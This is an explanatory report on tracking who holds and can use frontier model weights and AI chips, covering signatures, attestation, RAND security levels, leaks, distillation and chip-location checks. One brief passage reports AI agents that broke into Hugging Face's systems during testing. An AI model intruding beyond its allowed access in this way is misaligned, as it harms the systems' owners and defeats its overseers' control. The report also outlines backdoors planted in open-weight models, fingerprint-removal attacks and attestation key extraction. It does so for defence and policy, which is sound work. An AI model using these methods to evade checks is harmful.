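# Tracking who holds and who can use frontier AI model weights and computing power

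## What is being tracked, and why would anyone want a record of it?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They encode the model's abilities, and developers store them in files that can be copied like any others. Compute means either the hardware used to train and run models, chiefly specialised chips in large data centres, or the amount of calculation that hardware performs. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. Researchers and officials have therefore proposed records of who holds the weights of the most capable models, who holds the chips, and who can use either without holding it. Most schemes track only chips, only cloud customers or only weights files, and much of the difficulty lies in connecting these records.

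The models being tracked are frontier models, which RAND, an American research institute, defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced of their time. Laws usually go by the amount of calculation used in training, which is easier to measure. It is counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Suppose an invented model, Heron, has one trillion weights and is trained on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token if the model uses all its weights at every step. Heron's training run then takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a little over the threshold of 10^26 set in several laws.

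All that calculation produces a fairly small file. At two bytes per weight, Heron takes up two terabytes, which fit on an ordinary drive and can be sent out of the building in about 27 minutes over a network link of ten gigabits per second. An owner can detect a stolen chip by counting the chips that remain, so a register of chips can work like a register of cars, with a serial number and one holder at a time. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a register of weights needs more than a list of known copies. It has to record every event that produces a copy, including each export, transfer and loading onto a new machine.

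Engineers identify a file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's entire content. SHA-256, a common method, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit of one weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Two people in different places can therefore check that they hold the same file by comparing 64 characters. But hashes can't show that two files are related, because a trivially altered copy of Heron has a hash as different from Heron's as an unrelated file's would be.

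### The life of a weights file

During training, Heron's developer saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, every few hours so that a hardware fault does not wipe out the whole run. Dozens of checkpoints may be in storage before anyone outside has heard of the model. A developer that owns its data centre has sole custody of them. If it rents, the cloud provider shares custody, because it holds the disks and can copy or delete their contents, even where encryption keeps it from reading them. The engineers on the project have access. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that theft at this stage would do the most harm to the United States, because the internal models are ahead of anything on sale.

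At release, the developer copies the file to, say, five data centres in three countries that belong to two cloud companies. Several parties now have custody of it. Millions of customers have access through a chat page or an API (an interface by which one program calls another), but none of them has custody.

Engineers then make new versions of Heron. They compress it by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, which shrinks the file to half a terabyte but somewhat reduces its quality. They also fine-tune it, for instance for a law firm, by training it further on a narrower body of text. Each version can do most of what Heron does, but it is a new file with a new hash, so a register that lists only the original hash won't identify it.

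An outside evaluator then tests whether Heron can help with cyberattacks. The evaluator gets an account and perhaps a view of the model's internals on the developer's machines. The evaluator has access without custody, as long as it cannot copy the weights off those machines and the account closes when the work ends.

Last, a bank wants Heron on its own servers, and the developer agrees to deliver the file. The bank now has both custody and access, and the developer can no longer switch the model off or see what it does, unless it has built in some technical lock. Publishing a model's weights has the same effect, except that anybody may download them. Such a model is called open-weight. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* explains that a company can use one to keep sensitive material in-house, at a fraction of frontier prices. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used one after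 intruders broke into its systems in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own infrastructure, so that no attacker data left it. This also meant that no outside provider had a log of the work.

### The life of a chip

A chip's history is simpler, because the chip is in one place at a time. A contract manufacturer makes it to another company's design, such as Nvidia's, and a packaging plant joins it to its memory. The factories have custody during these months, but nobody has useful access, because a bare chip can't compute anything. A server maker mounts perhaps eight of the chips in one machine and sells the machine to a distributor, who sells it to the owner of a data centre. Custody passes with each delivery. The designer's sales records may stop at the server maker, leaving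 the final buyer's name in another company's records, and smugglers exploit this gap.

Once the machine is running, different parties hold custody and access. The owner of the data centre keeps custody and can shut the machine down. A tenant rents the chips over the internet, by the hour or by the year, and may sublet them to a firm whose name the owner never learns. Some years later, the owner sells the machine through a broker. The buyer acquires both custody and access, but may not receive the original papers.

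### Custody, access, provenance and location

Tracking model weights and tracking computing power involve the same four facts. Custody is possession, with the practical power to copy, move or switch off what is held. Access is the ability to use it without possessing it. Provenance is where it came from, and location is where it is now. In ordinary cases, an investigator who knows one of these facts can guess the other three. The cases that matter for tracking are mostly those where such guesses would be unreliable.

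Distillation, the training of a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", requires access to the teacher but not custody of its weights. The student's owner needs only an account with the teacher's developer. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to Congress for an industry body of leading developers, Meserole (2026) warned that distillation transfers the teacher's capabilities but not its safeguards. A US government memorandum of April 2026, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), describes "industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind by entities based mainly in China. Such a campaign would not appear even in a perfect register of who holds the teacher's weights, and only records of use could reveal it.

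Knowing who has custody of a model does not establish its provenance. The maker of WormGPT, a tool for criminals that appeared in 2023, had custody of the file, but the file descended from GPT-J, an open-weight model that other people had built and published. An investigator who seized the server would know the holder but still have to identify the parent model, and a hash would not help because fine-tuning had changed the file. Access does not establish provenance either, since a customer of a reseller's chatbot can use a model without knowing whose it is. Developers are testing identifiers inside the weights that link a model's outputs to their source, but Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* cautions that provenance tools do not guarantee the integrity of the source.

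Location is distinct from custody, access and provenance. A landlord in Malaysia may house racks that a company in Singapore owns and administers remotely, so even an accurate location for the chips does not show who can switch them off (custody against location). The company may rent the same racks to a tenant in a third country, who can then use the chips from across a border without their being moved (access against location). Two copies of Heron, one in Oregon and one on a stranger's laptop, have identical hashes and the same origin, so an investigator cannot use either to work out where the copies are (provenance against location).

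### Grades of access

Access comes in degrees, and the most careful attempt to grade them comes from work on outside evaluators. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. It rates a risk high if the access is the main mechanism of an attack, medium if the access meaningfully helps, and low if it contributes indirectly. The table adds a last row for full possession, which is outside the paper's scale.

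| Grade | What the user can do | Who has custody of the weights | Risk of model theft, per Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black box | Send questions and read answers, as in a chat service | Developer and its cloud providers | Medium, through distillation |
| AL2, grey box | Also see the probabilities behind each word, fine-tune, or inspect selected internals | Developer and its cloud providers | Medium for queries, high for reading internals |
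| AL3, white box | Read or change all the weights, and see the training data | Developer, if the user works in a sealed environment; otherwise the user too | High for reading weights, medium for changing them |
| Full possession | Copy, alter and run the model anywhere | The user | Not rated |

For tracking, the important distinction within AL3 is whether an evaluator who can read the weights can also export them. If the environment blocks export, the evaluator can inspect all the weights without having custody of them. Without that block, the evaluator could have custody within hours. Lower grades of access also carry risks. Hurel and colleagues rate plain query access as high-risk for jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). They judge access to the underlying computing infrastructure to be the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

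Their ratings are best read as a vocabulary. They are based on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and the authors call the levels indicative. Google supported the work. The ratings also leave out open-weight models, to which the scale does not apply because every user starts at the top of it.

### What a record has to be, and what it is for

The phrase "chain of custody" comes from the courts, where it means the documented history of a piece of evidence from seizure to trial. A police officer seals a sample in a bag and signs it, and everyone who later takes the bag signs for it and notes the time, so that the prosecution can show that the sample in court is the one from the scene. In US federal courts, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims, and a gap in the record often weakens the evidence without excluding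 it.

For weights and chips, the practice requires a record with three properties. It must be unbroken, covering every holder and every transfer. It must be attributable, so that each entry can be traced to a person or organisation who answers for it. And it must be tamper-evident, so that any later alteration leaves a visible trace. One way to achieve this is to include in each entry the hash of the entry before it, so that an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

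The first two requirements are hard to meet for model weights. A bag of evidence has one holder at a time, but each copy of a model has its own chain of holders, and one unrecorded copy can be the source of many more. Attribution fails when an intruder uses an engineer's stolen password, because the log then records the intruder's actions under the engineer's name. Tamper-evidence is technically the easiest of the three to supply, but it also protects false entries.

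Advocates claim four uses for such a record. One is detecting theft of weights and diversion of chips, by comparing expected movements with actual ones. Another is enforcing export rules, which depend on who receives an item and where. In 2024, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, listed export controls and licences for firms that receive weights among the government's options. Both require knowing who the recipients are.

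A third use is reconstructing incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* reports that when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company could only suspect that a frontier developer's system was responsible, until OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own. A fourth use is checking promises, such as a developer's promise to keep a model on its own systems or an evaluator's promise to destroy its copy. A record that shows an unauthorised transfer can prove that a promise was broken, but no log can prove that every copy of a deleted file is gone.

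There are also reasons to keep a more limited record. When NTIA considered a government programme to monitor these models, it warned that compelled disclosure could be intrusive and expose proprietary information. A complete list of where every copy of a frontier model is stored would also be an obvious target for thieves.

### Leaks so far

The clearest early example is the leak of Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta distributed the new language model to approved researchers, and within weeks the full weights were on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues attributed the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Takedown notices could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

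The next case came in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called "Miqu" on Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a commercial model from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an older Mistral model built on Meta's Llama 2. Because the leaked file was compressed, its hash would not have matched that of Mistral's original. In both cases, the file leaked through outsiders to whom the developer had given it, rather than through a break-in.

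Between then and December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. Related cases, both confirmed and alleged, concern other things. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software of the company's AI data centres, and OpenAI's 2025 complaint against the Chinese developer DeepSeek was about distillation. In autumn 2026, the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #192* that red-teamers (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages through flaws in third-party software. He added that such testers and other well-meaning intruders had carried out most of the important hacks up to then.

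The absence of a confirmed theft is only weak reassurance, because defences too weak to stop an intruder may also be too weak to detect one, and copying a file leaves the original in place. In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below level 3 of the five security levels in a RAND framework for protecting weights, which is roughly enough against criminals but too little against a capable state. The claim about the levels came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The evidence that Anthropic is vulnerable to capable states is firmer. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that the company acknowledged in an August risk report that its measures were insufficient against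 sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers.

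## How can copies of model weights be followed and controlled?

A developer can start by keeping a list of every copy of the weights. For each copy of Heron, the invented trillion-weight model, the list gives the file's hash, the machine that holds it, the person responsible for it and the reason it exists. Access logs record which account opened the file, when, and how much data then left the machine. A security team can check the list by scanning its storage every night and hashing every large file it finds. Comparing the results with the list reveals copies that nobody recorded and listed copies that somebody has moved or deleted.

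Logs are more useful if the developer also limits how fast data can leave. At ten megabits per second, Heron's file takes 18.5 days to send instead of 27 minutes, which gives the team time to notice. A thief who first compresses the weights to four bits each still needs more than four days. Anthropic announced this type of control in May 2025, when it tightened security around Claude Opus 4.

Logs don't record copies made on systems they don't cover. If an engineer puts a checkpoint on a test cluster that sends no logs, the inventory will look complete but omit that copy. RAND (2024) therefore urged developers to gather all copies on a few monitored systems and to cut the number of people with access to them. Neither measure was in wide use at the time, though RAND thought a developer could manage both within a year. RAND also listed extra, less secure copies of sensitive data and access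 that the organisation itself had approved among the ways weights could be stolen.

LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked through people who had approved access. In *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, Volkov cites leaks through people as a reason to adopt the secure rooms and locked-down computers that governments use for secret documents. He treats sharing weights with a business partner and giving an auditor access as much the same risk. A secure room would help with an auditor who can come to the developer, but not with a customer such as the bank, because the developer's log stops once the weights are delivered.

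### Signed files

A digital signature lets the recipient of a file check who vouches for it. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Because a large model comes as many files, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format in which one signature covers a list of every file and its hash. If someone changes a single weight, the file containing it no longer matches its listed hash, and if they update the listed hash to match, the signature check fails.

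Free tools exist for signing models and verifying the signatures. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of one such tool, which Sigstore built with OpenSSF, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. IBM's *Signature verification* gives users a command that checks a downloaded Granite model against an IBM identity. The check covers only the exact bundle that IBM signed, so the user must first make sure that no file has been added, removed or modified.

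Signatures are of limited use for tracking because a stolen copy of Heron carries the same valid signature as a legitimate one. Signing protects the recipient from a fake model much more than it protects the developer from theft. It also doesn't guarantee that the signer is honest. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends that producers attach signed claims about a model, and leaves users to decide whether they trust the identity behind them.

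That protection is still worth having. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes how ProjectDiscovery, a security firm, used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a small open-weight model from Alibaba. When the trigger appeared, the altered model disclosed a project's credentials. The same article covers guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia, which advises companies to establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves, and to record a missing signature as an open risk.

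Signatures can also link versions of a model whose hashes have nothing in common. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's use of signed provenance, a document that records what went into a file and how it was made. If Heron's developer compressed the model, the document would give the hash of the original, the compression program and its settings, and the hash of the result. An auditor with a complete set of these documents could trace any version back to the first checkpoint. An internet draft by Sharif proposes signatures for both full-precision and compressed weights, but no standards body has adopted it.

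These methods all depend on people being willing to sign models. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that Hugging Face let developers sign their uploads but few did, probably because managing the keys was tedious and slowed the upload. A thief who fine-tunes a stolen model has even less reason to sign the result.

### Keys for approved machines only

Encryption can make it impossible to use a model without leaving a record. The bank can copy the encrypted weights as often as it likes, but it needs the key to run the model, so whoever controls the key learns of each request for it. With ordinary encryption, however, a server must decrypt the weights into its memory to run Heron, and the server's administrator can usually read them there.

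A trusted execution environment is meant to close this gap. It is a protected area in which the processor isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains why several parties might want one. The model's owner fears that the data centre's operator will copy the weights, the operator fears that the model's software is malicious, and the customer fears that either of them will read its data.

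The model's owner also needs to confirm remotely that the protected area is real and check which program is running in it. Attestation provides this evidence. As the software loads, the processor computes a hash of it, called a measurement, which changes if even one line of the program changes. The processor signs the measurement with a key rooted in the hardware, and a verifier then follows a chain of certificates from that signature back to the chip's manufacturer.

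In September 2026 OPAQUE, an American company that sells confidential computing, published an open specification that uses these parts to control weights on somebody else's machines. It is called the Weight Custody Manifest, or WCM. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* and Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describe the exchange, which would run as follows if the bank took delivery of Heron:

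1. The developer encrypts the weights and writes a manifest, which identifies them and lists the approved software measurements and the hardware evidence required. The developer signs the manifest, and so does the custodian, the party that operates the key service.
2. The bank's server starts the serving program inside a trusted execution environment and asks the key service, or broker, for a challenge. This is a fresh value that works only once, so nobody can reuse yesterday's evidence.
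3. The processor signs a statement that binds together the challenge, the measurement of the program and a temporary public key made for this launch. If the manifest requires a graphics chip, that chip must supply signed evidence too.
4. The broker checks that it already trusts this manifest, that the certificates and signatures are valid, that nobody has revoked them, that the evidence is fresh, and that the measurement is on the approved list. If anything fails to match, it sends no key.
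5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key. Only the program that made the request can open it, so an intruder who relays the bank's evidence gets nothing readable.
6. The program decrypts Heron and starts serving. It must renew its permission at set intervals, and if the permission lapses, it must stop serving and wipe the key.

The last step gives the developer back some of the control it gave up at delivery. If the developer withdraws permission, the bank's copy should stop at the next renewal. With daily renewal, the copy could run for almost a day after permission is withdrawn. Renewing every minute would shorten the delay, but a short fault at the broker could then shut down the bank's service. A broker that keeps its logs would also have a dated list of every approved launch, which is close to the chain of custody that an ordinary inventory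 lacks.

The approved program is a weak point in the record, because a measurement shows that the expected software is running but not that it is safe. If the developer approves a serving program that can export the weights, the bank can use it to export them even inside an attested environment. Someone has to read the code before its measurement goes on the list, and again after every update. NVIDIA's design also does not cover faults in the application or the security of networks and storage outside the protected area.

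Physical attacks are harder to deal with. Researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a machine can sometimes defeat its protection and extract secret keys. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key behind it is authorised or was extracted by an attacker. If an attacker used an extracted key, the broker would send Heron's key to an unprotected machine and log the event as a normal launch. This weakness matters because the scheme is intended for customers who own the building, and so have physical access to the machine. A bank is unlikely to risk its contract and reputation by taking a server apart, but a state that had bought the same server through a front company might do so.

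### The evidence for WCM

OPAQUE released a public test suite of 91 cases in four levels. The cases cover signatures on manifests, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the links between a model and its derivatives. The reference software passes all 91. But the suite uses synthetic certificates in place of those from chip makers and skips the cryptographic checks on graphics chips, so a pass shows only that the program follows its own rules when given synthetic evidence.

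The public demonstration is even smaller. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, ran it for his article on the Agentic AI Foundation's site. The broker released a key for the approved measurement and refused one for a changed measurement, but the demonstration used a placeholder key, no model weights and no secure hardware. Siddique calls the 91 cases a self-test, not an independent certification, and warns that the reference code can't prove that a real machine has erased a key from its memory.

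OPAQUE also says that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. According to the company, two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds help users confirm that the published code produced the program they are running, but they provide little evidence about whether the program resists attack.

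No independent assessment of WCM appears to have been published by December 2026. OPAQUE has a commercial interest in the result because it sells hardware-backed proof of what a customer's AI ran and where, through a platform it launched in June (OPAQUE, 2026). The design is plausible because the underlying technique is older than WCM and other companies offer it. But it is unproven how well WCM would work with a frontier model spread over many chips and in the hands of a hostile customer.

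### RAND's security levels

How tightly a developer needs to control its model weights depends on which attackers it expects. RAND's 2024 framework has five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop professional criminals looking for an easy opportunity, and level 3 should stop organised crime and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 should withstand those agencies' top-priority operations.

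RAND set the levels by listing 38 ways to steal weights and asking experts how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A defence against a method belongs in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for at least one of the two stronger ones, so defences against them appear only at level 4 or 5. The scores roughly represent the centre of expert opinion and are not calculated averages. The experts agreed much less about states than about amateurs and criminals, so the upper levels, which matter most for the theft of a frontier model, are less well supported.

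In 2024, a developer trying to reach security level 3 had a set of benchmarks to work from. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, lists 262 controls for reaching that level, which address 31 of the more feasible methods of attack. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and estimates that an organisation can put them in place step by step within six to twelve months.

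Only some controls leave a custody record. In the government catalogue, these include the rules for logging events and protecting the logs, managing accounts, keeping an inventory of equipment, and documenting the transport of storage media. Together, they can show who was able to access a copy, who did so, and which disks left the building. Encryption and staff screening make theft harder but do not by themselves record the movement of copies. A separate list of controls from RAND includes both encrypting the weights and restricting access by role, but only the role restrictions identify who has access.

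Level 3 would be an improvement for most companies and would address the insider threat that RAND's experts agreed was a concern, but it isn't designed to keep out a capable state. For the highest levels of security, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special buildings with strictly separated systems and links that physically carry data in only one direction. RAND thinks developers could build them now with proven technology. Because these buildings would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND offered its 2024 levels as guidelines, but some laws now impose their own security duties on those who hold weights.

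### Recognising an altered copy

Suppose Heron leaks anyway, and the thief fine-tunes it and renames it. The hash no longer matches, but an investigator who obtains the file can compare its weights with Heron's. One simple measure is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. For matching lists of weights *a* and *b* from two models, it equals Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ²* × √Σ*bᵢ²*). For two unrelated lists of a million weights centred on zero, it will typically be within a few thousandths of zero. If the thief's training shifted each weight at random by about 5 per cent of a typical weight's size, the similarity between Heron and the stolen copy would be about 0.999.

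A careful thief can defeat this comparison by rearranging the model's internal units and adjusting the connections to match. The model still gives the same answers, but its weights no longer line up with Heron's. Better tests look for features that the rearrangement doesn't change. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), compared 21 open-weight models in 210 pairs and correctly identified every pair with a common origin. They also devised a test for pairs whose relationship someone has deliberately disguised.

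Investigators can often query a model only through an online service, without access to its files. In that case, they can send the same prompts to the service and to Heron, and count how often the two choose the same next word. If they agree much more often than unrelated models do, the service probably runs a descendant of Heron. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena tested this method on more than 600 models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). Between 90 and 95 per cent of the models they flagged were descendants, and they found 80 to 90 per cent of all the descendants in the test.

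Those are good results for a screening test, but the largest models tested had four billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. A match is also less reliable when descendants are rare. If ten out of 10,000 services ran a version of Heron, a test that catches 85 per cent of descendants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other models would find eight or nine of the ten, along with about 100 false alarms. A match can justify asking for the file, but it shouldn't be enough for an accusation.

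A developer can make leaked copies of a model identifiable by planting a fingerprint, for example by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. If each recipient gets a different fingerprint, the answer also points to whoever leaked the copy. Fingerprints often survive ordinary fine-tuning but are much less likely to survive deliberate attempts to remove them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery et al., 2025) describes attacks that defeated ten recent schemes while keeping the models useful.

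Even a reliable match between two models' weights shows only that one was derived from the other. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor in a model by changing about 0.02 per cent of its parameters, Help Net Security reports. A comparison of weights would correctly match that model to its parent but miss the backdoor.

### Distillation and published weights

Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, evades every method described so far because nobody copies the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights, and if it started from a different base model, comparing them with the teacher's will show no relationship. Similar answers are weak evidence of distillation, since two models may have learned from the same text, including text written by other AI models and posted online.

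Distillation shows up in the teacher model's access logs as large numbers of accounts sending systematic questions. Sharif's draft repeats second-hand figures from February 2026 of more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. A developer can close such accounts, limit the number of questions and hide the model's reasoning. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives, even if they make the student model more expensive or lower its quality, and that governments may need broader policy tools.

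Published weights pose the opposite problem because anyone may hold the file and nobody has to account for it. Users can still check a signature to confirm that a download matches the original, and a hosting site can count downloads. But the file is already readable, so no broker can control access by withholding a key, and Microsoft and Nvidia concede that the original developer can't control every copy or later change. Export rules are hard to apply to such files for the same reason. If Heron's developer published the four-bit version, its half-terabyte of weights would fit in the memory of a single server with eight H100 chips, and any owner of such a server could run it without telling anyone.

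## How can AI chips be followed after they are sold?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. To enforce those controls, officials need to know where a chip is long after its first sale, but the evidence on smuggling suggests that they often don't.

### Evidence of diversion

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the fullest public estimate of chip smuggling to China. It puts the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent confidence. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The rest is inferred from smuggling presumed to have gone undetected, so the upper end of the range is much less certain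 than the lower. Even the documented part includes allegations that prosecutors may still have to prove.

Customs figures offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, but trade statistics also disagree for other reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. Earlier estimates relied on even weaker evidence. In 2025 CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it cautioned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

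In March 2026, US prosecutors announced charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China against three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker. The case involves about $2.5 billion of servers. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the alleged conspirators tried to deceive inspectors by replacing machines already shipped to China with dummy servers bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

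Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises the New York Times's reporting on the case. US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and the case later passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a special licence to receive American goods. The listing is an administrative decision and does not prove that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The company says it obeys export law and has promised to cooperate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

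US intelligence officials also reportedly concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Even if true, the allegations would not show where any particular chip went.

### A register of serial numbers

The simplest way to follow chips is a central register of sales. For each sale, the seller enters the chip's serial number, the buyer, the date and the delivery address, and the buyer confirms receipt. The register shows within weeks if a distributor in Singapore reports selling 500 chips to a firm in Malaysia that never confirms them, or if two data centres claim to hold a chip with the same serial number.

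Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, keep such a register. BIS already receives export filings, but these record past shipments and don't show what a building contains today. Only one class of approved foreign data centres has to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year.

Register entries become less reliable with each resale. Nvidia sells some chips directly, some through server makers and some through a few large distributors, who pass them on to many small resellers around the world. Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships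 them to China and disappears. US export law still applies to the company, but the register would have no entries after the company's last one, which might be false. The original seller is generally not liable for what happens after the resale unless it knew of the plan or ignored warning signs.

Inspectors can test whether the entries are true by physically checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a company with 10,000 registered chips has secretly sold 10 per cent of them. If an inspector asks to see 30 chips chosen at random by serial number, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. If the company has sold only 1 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and the inspector needs a sample of about 300 to raise it to 95 per cent.

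These odds assume that the inspector can tell a real chip from a dummy, an assumption the alleged Super Micro scheme would have undermined. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors, on arrival, check the credentials of the company's representatives against those submitted beforehand, and test that the equipment works. A stronger check is to switch a chip on and use its built-in key to verify its identity. Inspections by video cost less, but a company could stage them or show the inspector synthetic footage.

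Inspectors could also ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would make it hard for an owner to first bring back a chip that had been moved to another country. Data centres already remove chips to replace faulty ones, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips that Avellar and Grunewald cite. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a swapped serial number, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

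### Measuring the distance to a chip

Location verification by signal delay can check a chip far more often than an inspector can visit. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built in, and returns the signed number. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

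Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. A signal that makes a round trip in *t* milliseconds covers at most 200*t* km, so the chip is at most 100*t* km away. If a landmark in Singapore gets its reply in 12 ms, the chip is within 1,200 km. It can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore at its nearest point, but it could be in Jakarta, about 900 km away. A reply in 3 ms would rule out Jakarta as well.

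Cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the true distance is usually much shorter than the limit. This makes the test less precise but not wrong. With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it look closer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. Even if the link carried signals at the full speed of light, a 12 ms reply would put the chip within 1,800 km of Singapore, which is short of China.

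A slow reply is therefore weak evidence of where a chip is. A chip that replies after 80 ms may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Singapore behind a congested network. Enforcement rules have to make the owner responsible for proving the chip's location, and repeated failures to confirm it should prompt an inspection.

The more serious attack is to extract the chip's secret key and have another computer answer in its place. A computer in Singapore could then sign the replies while the chip is used in China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats key extraction as the main security issue for this kind of tracking. Extraction takes specialised laboratory tools, which a small reseller is unlikely to own but a state could afford. An attacker who gained control of a landmark could also falsify its measurements.

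In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to identify chips without the key. When parts of a chip all try to update a shared counter at once, tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which they finish, and that order serves as a fingerprint. Tee and Happel recorded fingerprints from 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, then tried to recognise the same chips from new runs. They matched 98.8 per cent correctly from one run, and all of them when they took the better match of two.

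Combining the fingerprint with a distance limit will be harder than recognising the chip. Each fingerprinting run took about 2.9 seconds. If an attacker could finish it 1 per cent faster, the 29 ms saved would let the chip be 2,900 km farther away without detection. Tee and Happel acknowledge this risk, and they have not yet tested whether fingerprints stay stable when chips age, heat up or travel.

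### Tests on real chips

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives the best published accuracy figures for locating chips, based on tests of rented chips with public networks of measuring stations. With 168 usable stations, the test placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest station received a reply in 0.79 ms, so the chip could be at most 79 km from it. No station was as close to an older chip, a V100, and the error rose to 270 km. In both cases the method rejected all 11 false locations tested.

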